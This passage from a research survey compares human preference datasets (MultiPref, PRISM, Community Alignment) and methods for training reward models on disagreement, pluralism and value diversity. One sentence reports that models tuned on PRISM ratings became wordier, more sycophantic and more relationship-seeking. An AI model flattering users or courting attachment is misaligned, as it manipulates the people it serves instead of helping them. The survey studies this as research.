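| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the distributional model scored 0.615 on detection, 0.16 higher than the standard model, without losing accuracy. But the standard model did worse than guessing, so the improvement over guessing is only about 0.12. The distributional model still gets the order wrong almost four times in ten. It could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too weak to replace those annotators.

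### Strength, correction and personal taste

Other methods recover different parts of what a single label leaves out. ResponseRank, the method by Kaufmann and colleagues that uses agreement among MultiPref's annotators as a measure of strength, teaches the reward model which preferences are stronger than others. Take two comparisons, one with strong agreement and one with weak agreement. Let s₁ and s₂ be the leads that the reward model gives to the two winners. Training tries to maximise

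e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The first fraction is high only when s₁ is well above both s₂ and zero. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the weaker comparison. If both leads are 1, the product of the fractions is 0.31. If the stronger comparison has a lead of 1.5 and the weaker one 0.5, the product rises to 0.39, so training favours a larger lead where annotators agreed.

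ResponseRank gained three points on RewardBench 2 and matched the ordinary method's final score there with about 30% fewer pairs. Random strength rankings also improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, probably because they reduced overfitting. They did not help on RewardBench 2, so ResponseRank's gain there seems to come from information about agreement.

The researchers had also hoped to use response times, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. This failed on MultiPref, perhaps because its annotators also had to rate truthfulness and give reasons, which took time regardless of how strong their preference was.

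Most datasets have only one label per pair, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead uses the language model's own training to estimate how far to trust each label. The method is a version of DPO, a preference-tuning method that needs no reward model. It allows that a label may be correct or reversed, or that the pair may have no clear winner.

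The method uses as evidence how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If the chosen response is unusually far ahead, the method reinforces the label. If the rejected response is well ahead, it mostly trains against the label. When neither is far ahead, it gives more weight to keeping the two close together. The first part of training uses ordinary DPO because this evidence contains little information at that stage.

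Cho and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, the method's answers won 60.5% of the time on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on 200 prompts, the lead over the best competitor shrank to 0.25 percentage points (56.75% against 56.5%).

The method helped most when the labels were bad. With Qwen2.5-7B on two relatively clean datasets, it performed about as well as DPO. After the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, it won 72.3% of the time on one dataset and 69.5% on the other.

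On MultiPref, the weight for "no clear winner" averaged 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on split pairs and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The order is right, but the differences are so small that training would treat the three groups almost alike.

Most of the benefit comes from reversing labels. In tests on a small model, removing that option cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the "no clear winner" option cut it only to 57.6%. Reversing a label is useful when the annotator clicked the wrong button. But a sincere choice by someone with unusual tastes also goes against the model's leanings, and reversing it may teach the model the opposite of what that person wanted.

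Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, try to keep such people's tastes separate. They divide each person's reward for a response into two parts:

reward for person u = shared reward + personal adjustment for u

The shared part comes from everyone's choices, and the adjustment only from person u's choices. An adjustment can reverse a shared preference, so the model can represent someone who dislikes what most people like. Deleting all the adjustments shows how much they contributed.

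The researchers tried combining a shared part with personal adjustments on two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, they used data from 200 people, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part predicted new choices about three percentage points better than an existing reward model did, and deleting the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The adjustments had no reliable benefit in PRISM either. For people the model had not seen before, an adjustment based on five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone.

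Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on 60 invented users with known preferences, because a method that cannot find personal tastes would produce the same result. The reward fitted to each user predicted that user's choices about 40 points better than a reward fitted to another user. The researchers also planted two groups with opposing preferences in PRISM's data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%.

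The method would probably have found differences as strong and simple as these, but it could have missed subtler ones. Even among the invented users, it matched only about half to their own preferences. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the Arena analysis, in which Fradkin and colleagues estimated that tastes vary a lot. They studied different people and used a different statistical model, so either result could be specific to its data.

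### When a majority label is enough

Majority labels make sense when one response is really better. Suppose one of two programs has a bug and each annotator spots it 80% of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out how much noise the labels can contain before majority voting stops being the best way to recover the truth.

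A majority can deserve more trust than its margin suggests. With the same annotators, and no prior reason to suspect one program more than the other, a three-to-one vote is right 94% of the time, although the majority has only 75% of the votes. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports that majority voting was generally underconfident in this way across 39 sets of human labels.

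This argument depends on most annotators being right. If only 40% of them notice a subtle error, a majority vote of five will be right just 32% of the time, less often than a single annotator. The argument also doesn't apply to questions of taste, which have no correct answer. If three people prefer a short response and one prefers a long one, the best estimate is that most people, but not all, prefer the short one. Errors in the responses played a part in only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, so in most cases the majority probably had no mistake to correct.

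A second argument for majority labels is that a chatbot usually has to give one answer. If 70% of people prefer A and the developer knows nothing about the person asking, A is the best guess. Local stability does not contradict this, because its limit is 100% for a list of one model.

The majority's preferred answer is the best guess only if people care roughly equally about the choice. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 point to each of them, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 3 points to each of them. A majority label would favour A, although B gives a higher average benefit (1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for A).

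A chatbot can also respond to an ambiguous prompt by asking what the user wants. If someone tells it to pretend to be a database server, it could ask whether they want an introduction or a command prompt. Developers who want this behaviour need to know which prompts people interpret differently, but majority labels don't record those differences.

Automated tests can also discourage models from asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, almost the same rate as when they agreed. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification.

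Accurate probabilities alone would not protect a minority, because preference tuning exaggerates small leads. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a perfectly calibrated reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by

e^(0.41/β)

where β is the penalty for straying from the starting model. If the two responses were equally likely at first, a β of 1 would produce A 60% of the time. OpenAI used 0.02, which multiplies the odds by several hundred million. Training in practice stops well before that point, but it moves in the same direction. A developer who keeps the full labels therefore also has to do something different with disputed pairs, such as leaving them out, training the model to ask a question or adapting its answers to the user.

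The harm done by majority labels also depends on whether the same people are outvoted each time. In the two-camp population, 60% of people agree with the majority on all 15 pairs, and the other 40% on none. In the ten-group population, each person agrees with the majority on between 7 and 13 of the 15 pairs.

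## PRISM: ratings linked to each participant's background

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that links every rating to the profile of the person who gave it. The team surveyed 1,500 people about their backgrounds and opinions and had 1,396 of them talk to language models. They built the dataset for questions that researchers cannot answer with Arena or MultiPref, such as whether the people who are repeatedly outvoted share a religion, an age group or a country.

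### The survey and the conversations

The survey covered age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. Participants also reported how they used language models, described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They used sliders to rate their agreement with statements about models. Nearly everyone wanted factual answers (an average of 89 out of 100). They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values or culture, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

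Next, each participant was to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. "Unguided" conversations could be about anything. "Values guided" conversations had to be about something important to the participant, such as work, family or religion. "Controversy guided" conversations had to be about something on which people in the participant's community or country disagree. Participants wrote all the prompts themselves.

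For each opening prompt, the software drew four of 21 models at random and showed their answers without naming the models. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and the participant rated two answers from it at every later turn. Ratings from later turns therefore compare answers from the same model, and they lie closer together.

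Sliders record how much better a participant rates one answer than another, which a vote does not. But a 70 from one person may mean the same as a 50 from another.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their chosen model had done on qualities such as fluency and safety, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. They also wrote an average of 29 words on what was good, bad or missing. The importance participants had given each quality in the survey was only weakly related to how much they later said it had influenced them.

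Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. They told the models to keep answers to about 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings, but the answers still averaged 89 words. The study ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023 and produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Its models, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now old.

### Who took part

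All participants came from Prolific, which also supplied MultiPref's annotators. They earned £9 an hour and had to be fluent in English and have a laptop or desktop computer. About 99% of the text is in English. The participants are more varied than the early contractors, but 65% are white and 59% have a university degree.

For the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues ordered samples of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Cyberattacks interrupted some sessions, and Prolific replaced some participants who later came back, so the samples grew to 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US. They also matched the census less closely. The researchers then selected subsets of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US that are within about seven percentage points of census proportions, though the UK subset still has too few people over 65 and the US subset has too many white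 people. Exact matching is impossible at this size because it would require fractions of a person, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. The researchers did not match the samples on education, income or politics.

Elsewhere they tried to give each region a similar number of places, but one or two countries often dominate a region:

| Region of birth | Participants | Largest countries |
|---|---|---|
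| United States | 338 | – |
| Europe without the UK | 313 | Spain (19) |
| United Kingdom | 292 | – |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia (65), New Zealand (64) |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa (91) |
| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel (47) |
| Canada | 50 | – |

A finding about "the Middle East" in PRISM is therefore a finding about 47 Israelis and three other people.

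### Who talks about what

In the first of the paper's three case studies, Kirk and colleagues examined whether people from different backgrounds start different conversations. They used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, which sorted about 70% of them into 22 topics. They then compared each group's share of the prompts on a topic with its share of the participants. The 21 non-binary participants, for example, were 1.4% of the sample but wrote 14 of the 286 prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity (4.9%), or 3.5 times their expected share.

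The type of conversation strongly influenced which topics came up. Participants discussed abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict in controversy-guided conversations, relationships and religion in values-guided ones, and recipes and travel in unguided ones. A regression that controlled for conversation type still showed links between topics and participants' backgrounds. Older people talked more about elections and travel than the youngest group did, and people in almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Of the 638 links tested, 73 were statistically significant at a level where chance would produce about six.

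Background and kind of conversation together explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt fell under a given topic, averaged over the 22 topics. This measure is always low for rare topics, even when groups differ greatly in how often they raise them. If half of all participants raised a topic in 6% of their prompts and the other half in 2%, the first half would be three times as likely to raise it. Knowing which half someone belonged to would still explain only about 1% of the variation.

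People from different backgrounds also ask the same things. The researchers found 273 clusters of nearly identical prompts, and 84% were at least as mixed as random draws of participants. The clusters averaged fewer than four prompts, so most were too small to look unusually uniform. One of the larger clusters contained 14 versions of "Does God exist?", half from religious participants and half from non-religious ones.

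### How rankings change with the sample

For the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants. They included equal numbers of each kind of conversation for each person. They turned the ratings of opening answers into wins and losses, and treated gaps of up to five points as ties.

PRISM ranks models using a hypothetical endless series of challenges to a current champion. In each one, a randomly chosen challenger replaces the champion with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins in their direct comparisons. Each model's score is the share of time it spends as champion. With only two models, one that wins 60% of comparisons would be champion 60% of the time.

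The ranking depended on what people talked about. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The ranking also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 2 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

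The regional shifts in model rankings are weak evidence of cultural differences. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, and the top ten models had similar scores. Only 60 PRISM participants were born in Asia, so a model could easily move several places in that group's ranking by chance.

A comparison with Arena is more reliable because it uses far more votes. Across 14 models in both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that PRISM's controversial prompts, its more varied participants or their incentives could explain this. Arena's voters often want help with a task, while PRISM's paid participants may prefer a chatbot that is more interesting to argue with about a topic such as abortion. The request for short answers may also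 have removed an advantage the GPT models had.

### Whose ratings choose the model

Developers who collect feedback from one group often release the resulting model to everyone. The third case study estimates how much this matters. Training a separate model on each group's feedback would have been expensive, so Kirk and colleagues had groups choose among the 21 finished models. Each sample of participants chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers then calculated the wider population's average rating of that model, which they call the population's welfare.

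For example, suppose 60% of people give model P an average rating of 70 and model Q an average of 60, while the other 40% give P an average of 40 and Q an average of 75.

| Who chooses | Model chosen | Welfare of the majority | Welfare of the minority | Welfare of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | P | 70 | 40 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 |
| Everyone | Q | 60 | 75 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 75 = 66 |

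If only the majority chooses, its members gain 10 points and the minority loses 35. A small sample can lead to the same mistake even if it is drawn fairly. P, the majority's choice, wins whenever fewer than 22% of the sample belong to the minority. That happens in 22% of samples of three people, 17% of samples of ten and almost no samples of a hundred.

The researchers repeated such draws many times, taking 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole UK or US sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. They called one way of sampling better than another if it was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare. By this standard, larger samples generally did better than smaller ones. In the US, sampling only men led to worse results for the population than sampling from everyone.

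Sampling only white Americans appeared to give slightly better results for the US population as a whole than a representative sample of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off. White participants supply most of the ratings in the overall average, so the average can rise even when results get worse for a minority.

No model came close to being everyone's favourite. Even the model Americans chose most often was their favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. If all four had been equally good, each would have been chosen 25% of the time.

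The groups may have picked different models because they have different tastes or because they asked about different things, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Average ratings are comparable only if people use the slider in the same way. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the share of conversations in which people chose a model, which does not depend on how they use the slider, and got similar results.

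### Reward models trained on PRISM

Choosing among finished models only approximates training, but later researchers have trained reward models on the ratings themselves. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on PRISM and tested it on 278 people whose ratings were not used in training. It correctly predicted which of two answers they preferred in 64% of cases, about three percentage points better than a half-billion-parameter model.

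What such a model learns is the subject of a study by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained 25 small reward models on different subsets of PRISM's participants, so that each pair of answers was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. Their measure of memorisation is

P(correct | pair in training data) − P(correct | pair not in training data)

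If models trained on a pair favour the right answer with a probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it do so with a probability of 0.6, the pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.3. The researchers then tested which features of the answers, participants and conversations predicted these scores.

The strongest predictor in PRISM was which models had written the two answers. The reward models had no access to the models' names, but they apparently learned to detect each model's style and which styles participants tended to like. This helped on average because participants preferred some models to others, but on unseen pairs it often led to errors when a generally unpopular model had written the better answer. A developer who trains on PRISM today may partly be rewarding resemblance to a popular model from 2023.

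The reward models also applied simple rules too widely. On unseen pairs they favoured long answers that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise the exceptions, such as when a participant preferred a one-word reply or a refusal. Participants' backgrounds only modestly helped predict what the models memorised.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models mostly memorised pairs with a large gap in ratings, and argue that they should memorise difficult, close cases instead. But the training method used on PRISM took the size of that gap into account, which may have encouraged the models to memorise those pairs. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although performance on held-out data was best after one, so an ordinary reward model would probably memorise less. A model three times as large gave broadly the same results.

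The same study covers Community Alignment, where one model wrote every answer, so the reward models could not rely on differences in style between models. Instead, they picked up signs of how participants were recruited. They did much worse on unseen participants with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

Because PRISM links each rating to a participant, researchers also use it to adapt models to individuals. This is hard because each participant supplies so little data, about 19.5 comparisons according to *EXACT* (2026). In that paper, separate reward models for ten participants were right 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model. Ten people supply only about 200 comparisons, so some of these results could be luck. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses at most 100 or 150 comparisons per person when training on a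 set of rated Reddit summaries, but uses all of the PRISM data. Pooling information from similar users can help. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this and reaches 65% accuracy, averaged over groups of users, on a benchmark that includes PRISM and Arena.

In the most direct test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from the original study returned two years later to talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Another had a written description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had tuned a third on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and a fourth on the same ratings with a learned code for each participant.

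People preferred both tuned models to the other two, but the personal codes added little beyond the pooled ratings. This fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal adjustments brought no reliable benefit on PRISM. The tuned models also became wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and participants preferred this in their short conversations. Everyone who judged the models had supplied some of the training data, so the experiment does not show how much other people would like them.

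### Separating the person, the topic and the model

The effect of the model is the easiest to isolate because the software assigned models to opening prompts at random. If one model gets higher opening ratings than another, the reason isn't that its users were easier to please. But participants chose their own topics. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, if men asked more about aliens and GPT-4 knew little about them, men would appear to dislike GPT-4 even if women would have rated the same answers just as low.

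Comparing people within one topic would help, but the ratings quickly become too sparse. PRISM has about 30,000 rated opening answers. Leaving out the unsorted prompts and dividing the rest among 22 topics and 21 models gives roughly 45 ratings per combination, of which people born in Asia would supply about two. Even many of the comparisons between men and women rest on a handful of participants.

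Length, formatting, stock phrases and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in opening ratings. PRISM's 21 models may give much the same answers on questions of value, a problem that Community Alignment later addressed.

People also use the slider differently, which adds to the confusion. Suppose one participant rates two answers 75 and 70, and another rates two answers 5 and 20. The second participant may be a harsh marker, or the models may serve that person badly. Adjusting everyone's ratings to the same average would correct for harsh marking, but it would also hide cases where the models serve someone badly.

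Raj tried correcting for each person's habits by fitting

rating = multiplier × reward model's score + starting point

with a separate multiplier and starting point for every participant, pulled towards the average where the data were thin. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, so most of the error remained. Of six traits tested, only gender had a reliable link to people's starting points, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. The six include political orientation, which is not among the demographic questions that Kirk and colleagues list, so this result needs checking.

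The cleanest way to compare raters would be to have many people rate the same answer to the same prompt. This happened 40 times by accident in PRISM, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Eight people typed "hello", got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it scores from 21 to 100. In 44 other cases, a participant received identical answers from different models, and the scores they gave those answers differed by 6 points on average.

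The contrast suggests that people rate the same text differently, but it exaggerates how much. Someone who sees two identical answers side by side will score them alike, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found much larger gaps when the same people rated answers that were similar but not identical. Participants who received the same answer also saw different alternatives next to it, which may have made it look better or worse. Most of the 40 cases are greetings, and 26 involve only two people. In one of the few cases on a serious subject, a model answered "yes" to the question "Does God exist?", and three people rated that answer 71, 17 and 17.

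Researchers can therefore use PRISM to link people's backgrounds to the topics they raise and the ratings they give, but they can rarely tell from it whether two people would disagree about the same answer.

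## Community Alignment: changing the answers people choose between

PRISM took its answers from 21 models, but Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta, concluded in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the models expressed much the same values. The team then built Community Alignment, a dataset in which a single model writes all the candidate responses and is instructed to make them differ.

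Zhang and colleagues argue that a diverse panel is not enough if all the answers are alike, as when a grieving user is offered only secular replies. Some gaps are unavoidable because a prompt has unlimited possible answers and any dataset compares only a few of them, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. The gaps do most harm if people often want answers that models seldom write, so Zhang and colleagues put the same prompts to people and to models.

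### Two dimensions of values

The team compared people's values with those of models along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey.

One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, while those at the secular-rational end stress reason and individual choice. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to be wary of outsiders, while those at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, the environment and having a say in public decisions. The underlying questions cover, for example, how important God is in someone's life and whether they would sign a petition.

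These values can also matter in ordinary requests. For example, a chatbot giving career advice could emphasise a steady income (survival) or work the person believes in (self-expression).

The researchers first ran an exploratory study in five countries, with about 200 people in each. Participants also wrote their own ideal answers to four prompts. Of the four value dimensions considered, these two stood out most in what people wanted.

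### What 15,000 people chose

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and chose the best of four answers. Most people took the survey in their country's main language, but half of the Indian participants used English.

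Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the answers. For each prompt, one answer was the model's default reply. For the rest, the researchers prompted it for answers with different perspectives on a value dimension, then hand-picked one from each end and a balanced one. About 70% of the prompts used the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the others concerned gender roles or individualism.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, and averaged each person's scores. People's averages varied widely within every country. The five countries looked much alike, although Inglehart and Welzel had used these dimensions to explain differences between countries. The researchers suspect the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

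They then gave the prompts to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o compare every answer with the balanced one. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on the survey answers 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. To measure the overlap with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Only 41% did, and the rest were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

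That figure leaves out the most popular answer, Llama's default reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that end of the scale two answers out of four. But an American who usually preferred the default could still be among the 59%. When the default was included, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country remained on the survival side.

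The exclusion also leaves only five or six relevant choices per American. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts would have concerned the two dimensions, and the remaining choices amount to about three per dimension if the prompts were evenly split. Someone who picked at random among the non-default answers three times per dimension would score at or above the middle of a given dimension 63% of the time, and of both 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were near the middle, random clicking would produce a figure close to 41%. The survey is good evidence that people often choose traditional and survival answers when they can, but weaker evidence that 59% of them have stable preferences that no model meets.

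### How alike the models' answers are

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found a similar lean with a different method in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They put ten values-survey questions to 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on Inglehart and Welzel's map, and the other ten all landed on the self-expression side. On the map's other dimension, six were on the secular-rational side and four on the traditional side. Their exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries.

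Zhang and colleagues used everyday prompts partly because a model's survey answers often reflect different values from its ordinary answers. This mismatch could explain why the two studies had conflicting results on traditional values, though they also tested different models.

The models also leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B praised civic engagement and inclusivity, while in Hindi it stressed that Wikipedia is free, neutral and saves time.

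Developers usually get varied answers by raising a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. But a model can give the same secular advice in many different words, and in this study higher temperatures did not consistently produce a wider range of values.

Researchers disagree about how uniform models are in general. Jiang and colleagues (2025) described an "Artificial Hivemind" in which different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,150 of that study's answers, made up of 50 metaphors about time from each of 43 models. About 90% compared time to a river, but dozens of other comparisons also appeared.

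The original study counted two answers as nearly the same if software gave them a similarity score above 0.8, and 61% of pairs passed this threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also passed it because they answered the same prompt. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but less than first appeared. People also like to compare time to a river, but nobody had measured how varied their answers would be. The five-country survey partly fills this gap by comparing models with people, though its participants chose between answers instead of writing them.

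Preference tuning may itself make answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators tend to favour answers to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on their choices then rewards conventional answers. The same paper finds that tuning need not reduce variety and that some models' answers are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

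### Writing the answers together

Most preference datasets sample their candidate responses independently, so that each attempt starts afresh without reference to the others. If a traditional answer comes up with probability p, four attempts will include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴

Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of such sets contained a traditional answer, averaged across models. That corresponds to about a 4% chance that any one answer is traditional. At that rate, it would take about 23 answers per prompt to include a traditional one 60% of the time, and more if some prompts hardly ever produce one.

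Community Alignment instead uses negatively-correlated sampling, which means generating candidate responses together so that each is unlike the others. The instruction is "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one output, so it can take earlier answers into account as it writes later ones. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values did not fall.

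One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o answered it four times independently, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the chat as human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. People could reasonably prefer different replies from the second set.

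The method works because models have learned about more values than their answers usually express. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that a tuned model can describe how answers should be distributed but doesn't reproduce that distribution when asked for one answer at a time. Simple changes to a prompt's wording can also help. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the strongest rewordings, such as telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

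Even with negatively-correlated sampling, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

### Testing whether models can learn the preferences

To test whether the extra variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three versions of the data, each with up to four candidate responses per prompt. The first had answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote independently of one another, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had answers that Llama wrote as a set.

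They did not use the ratings from PRISM's participants. Instead, GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a particular value, as if every annotator were, say, strongly traditional. The researchers repeated this for each of the four values and tried to teach the resulting preferences to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used four methods:

- Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions, without retraining it.
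- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write new answers and rewards those that GPT-4o thinks express the value better than an answer from the dataset.

GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means GPT-4o detected no overall shift towards the value. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across both model sizes and the three retraining methods.

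| Value taught | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Answers one model wrote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%, which is roughly right for three of the values. For secular-rational values, the win rate reached 70% only once, probably because the original models already leaned that way. With prompt steering included, the answers written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was the smaller model steered towards survival values, which won 43% of the time with those answers and 49% with PRISM's.

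Ordinary sampling gave poor results because when four answers express a value equally, GPT-4o has no basis for choosing one. The researchers broke such ties arbitrarily, so in those cases the choices used for training were effectively random.

The GRPO comparison is not completely even, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model varied. Some models broke down under a weak penalty, and those trained on PRISM's answers began to reply "no" to almost everything. In six of eight cases, the researchers therefore used a stronger penalty with PRISM's answers than with answers written together, which limited how far the model could change. But the gap does not depend on the difference in penalties. When the smaller model learned traditional values under the same penalty, it won 51% of the time with independent answers and 83% with answers written together. DPO, which used the same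 penalty in nearly every run, also shows a large gap.

A more basic concern is that GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results. On 120 comparisons the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a model can learn a consistent preference from a given set of answers. GPT-4o's preference was the same for all three versions of the data, so its mistakes cannot explain why training worked much better on one version.

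This is a good defence of the finding that ordinary sampling fails, but it is less convincing as a defence of the new method's success. A model can win by exaggerating whatever GPT-4o treats as a sign of traditional values, and no people rated the results. Real annotators are also less one-sided than a judge that always applies the same preference. In the five-country survey, people's average scores clustered around the balanced middle.

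### The dataset

Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 human annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chose among four answers, which gives three pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, or about 700,000 pairs overall. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported almost 200,000 comparisons, before a second round of collection in the autumn of 2025.

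A data-labelling company hired the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They first judged answers to preset prompts, then wrote their own prompts after being told, like PRISM's participants, to talk about something important to them. Conversations lasted two to four turns, and the typical annotator completed 26 of them, compared with six in PRISM. In the opening turn, people chose between Llama's default reply and three answers generated together. In later turns, all four answers were generated together. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

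At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap, apart from one limited to safety, although MultiPref already had four annotators for every pair and HelpSteer2 had three to five, and *Diverging Preferences* had made their individual labels available. Community Alignment improves on these datasets by having more people per prompt and more information about them. If ten people split evenly between two answers, and every division of opinion in the population was equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that between 27% and 73% of the population prefers the first. With four people split evenly, the range is 19% to 81%.

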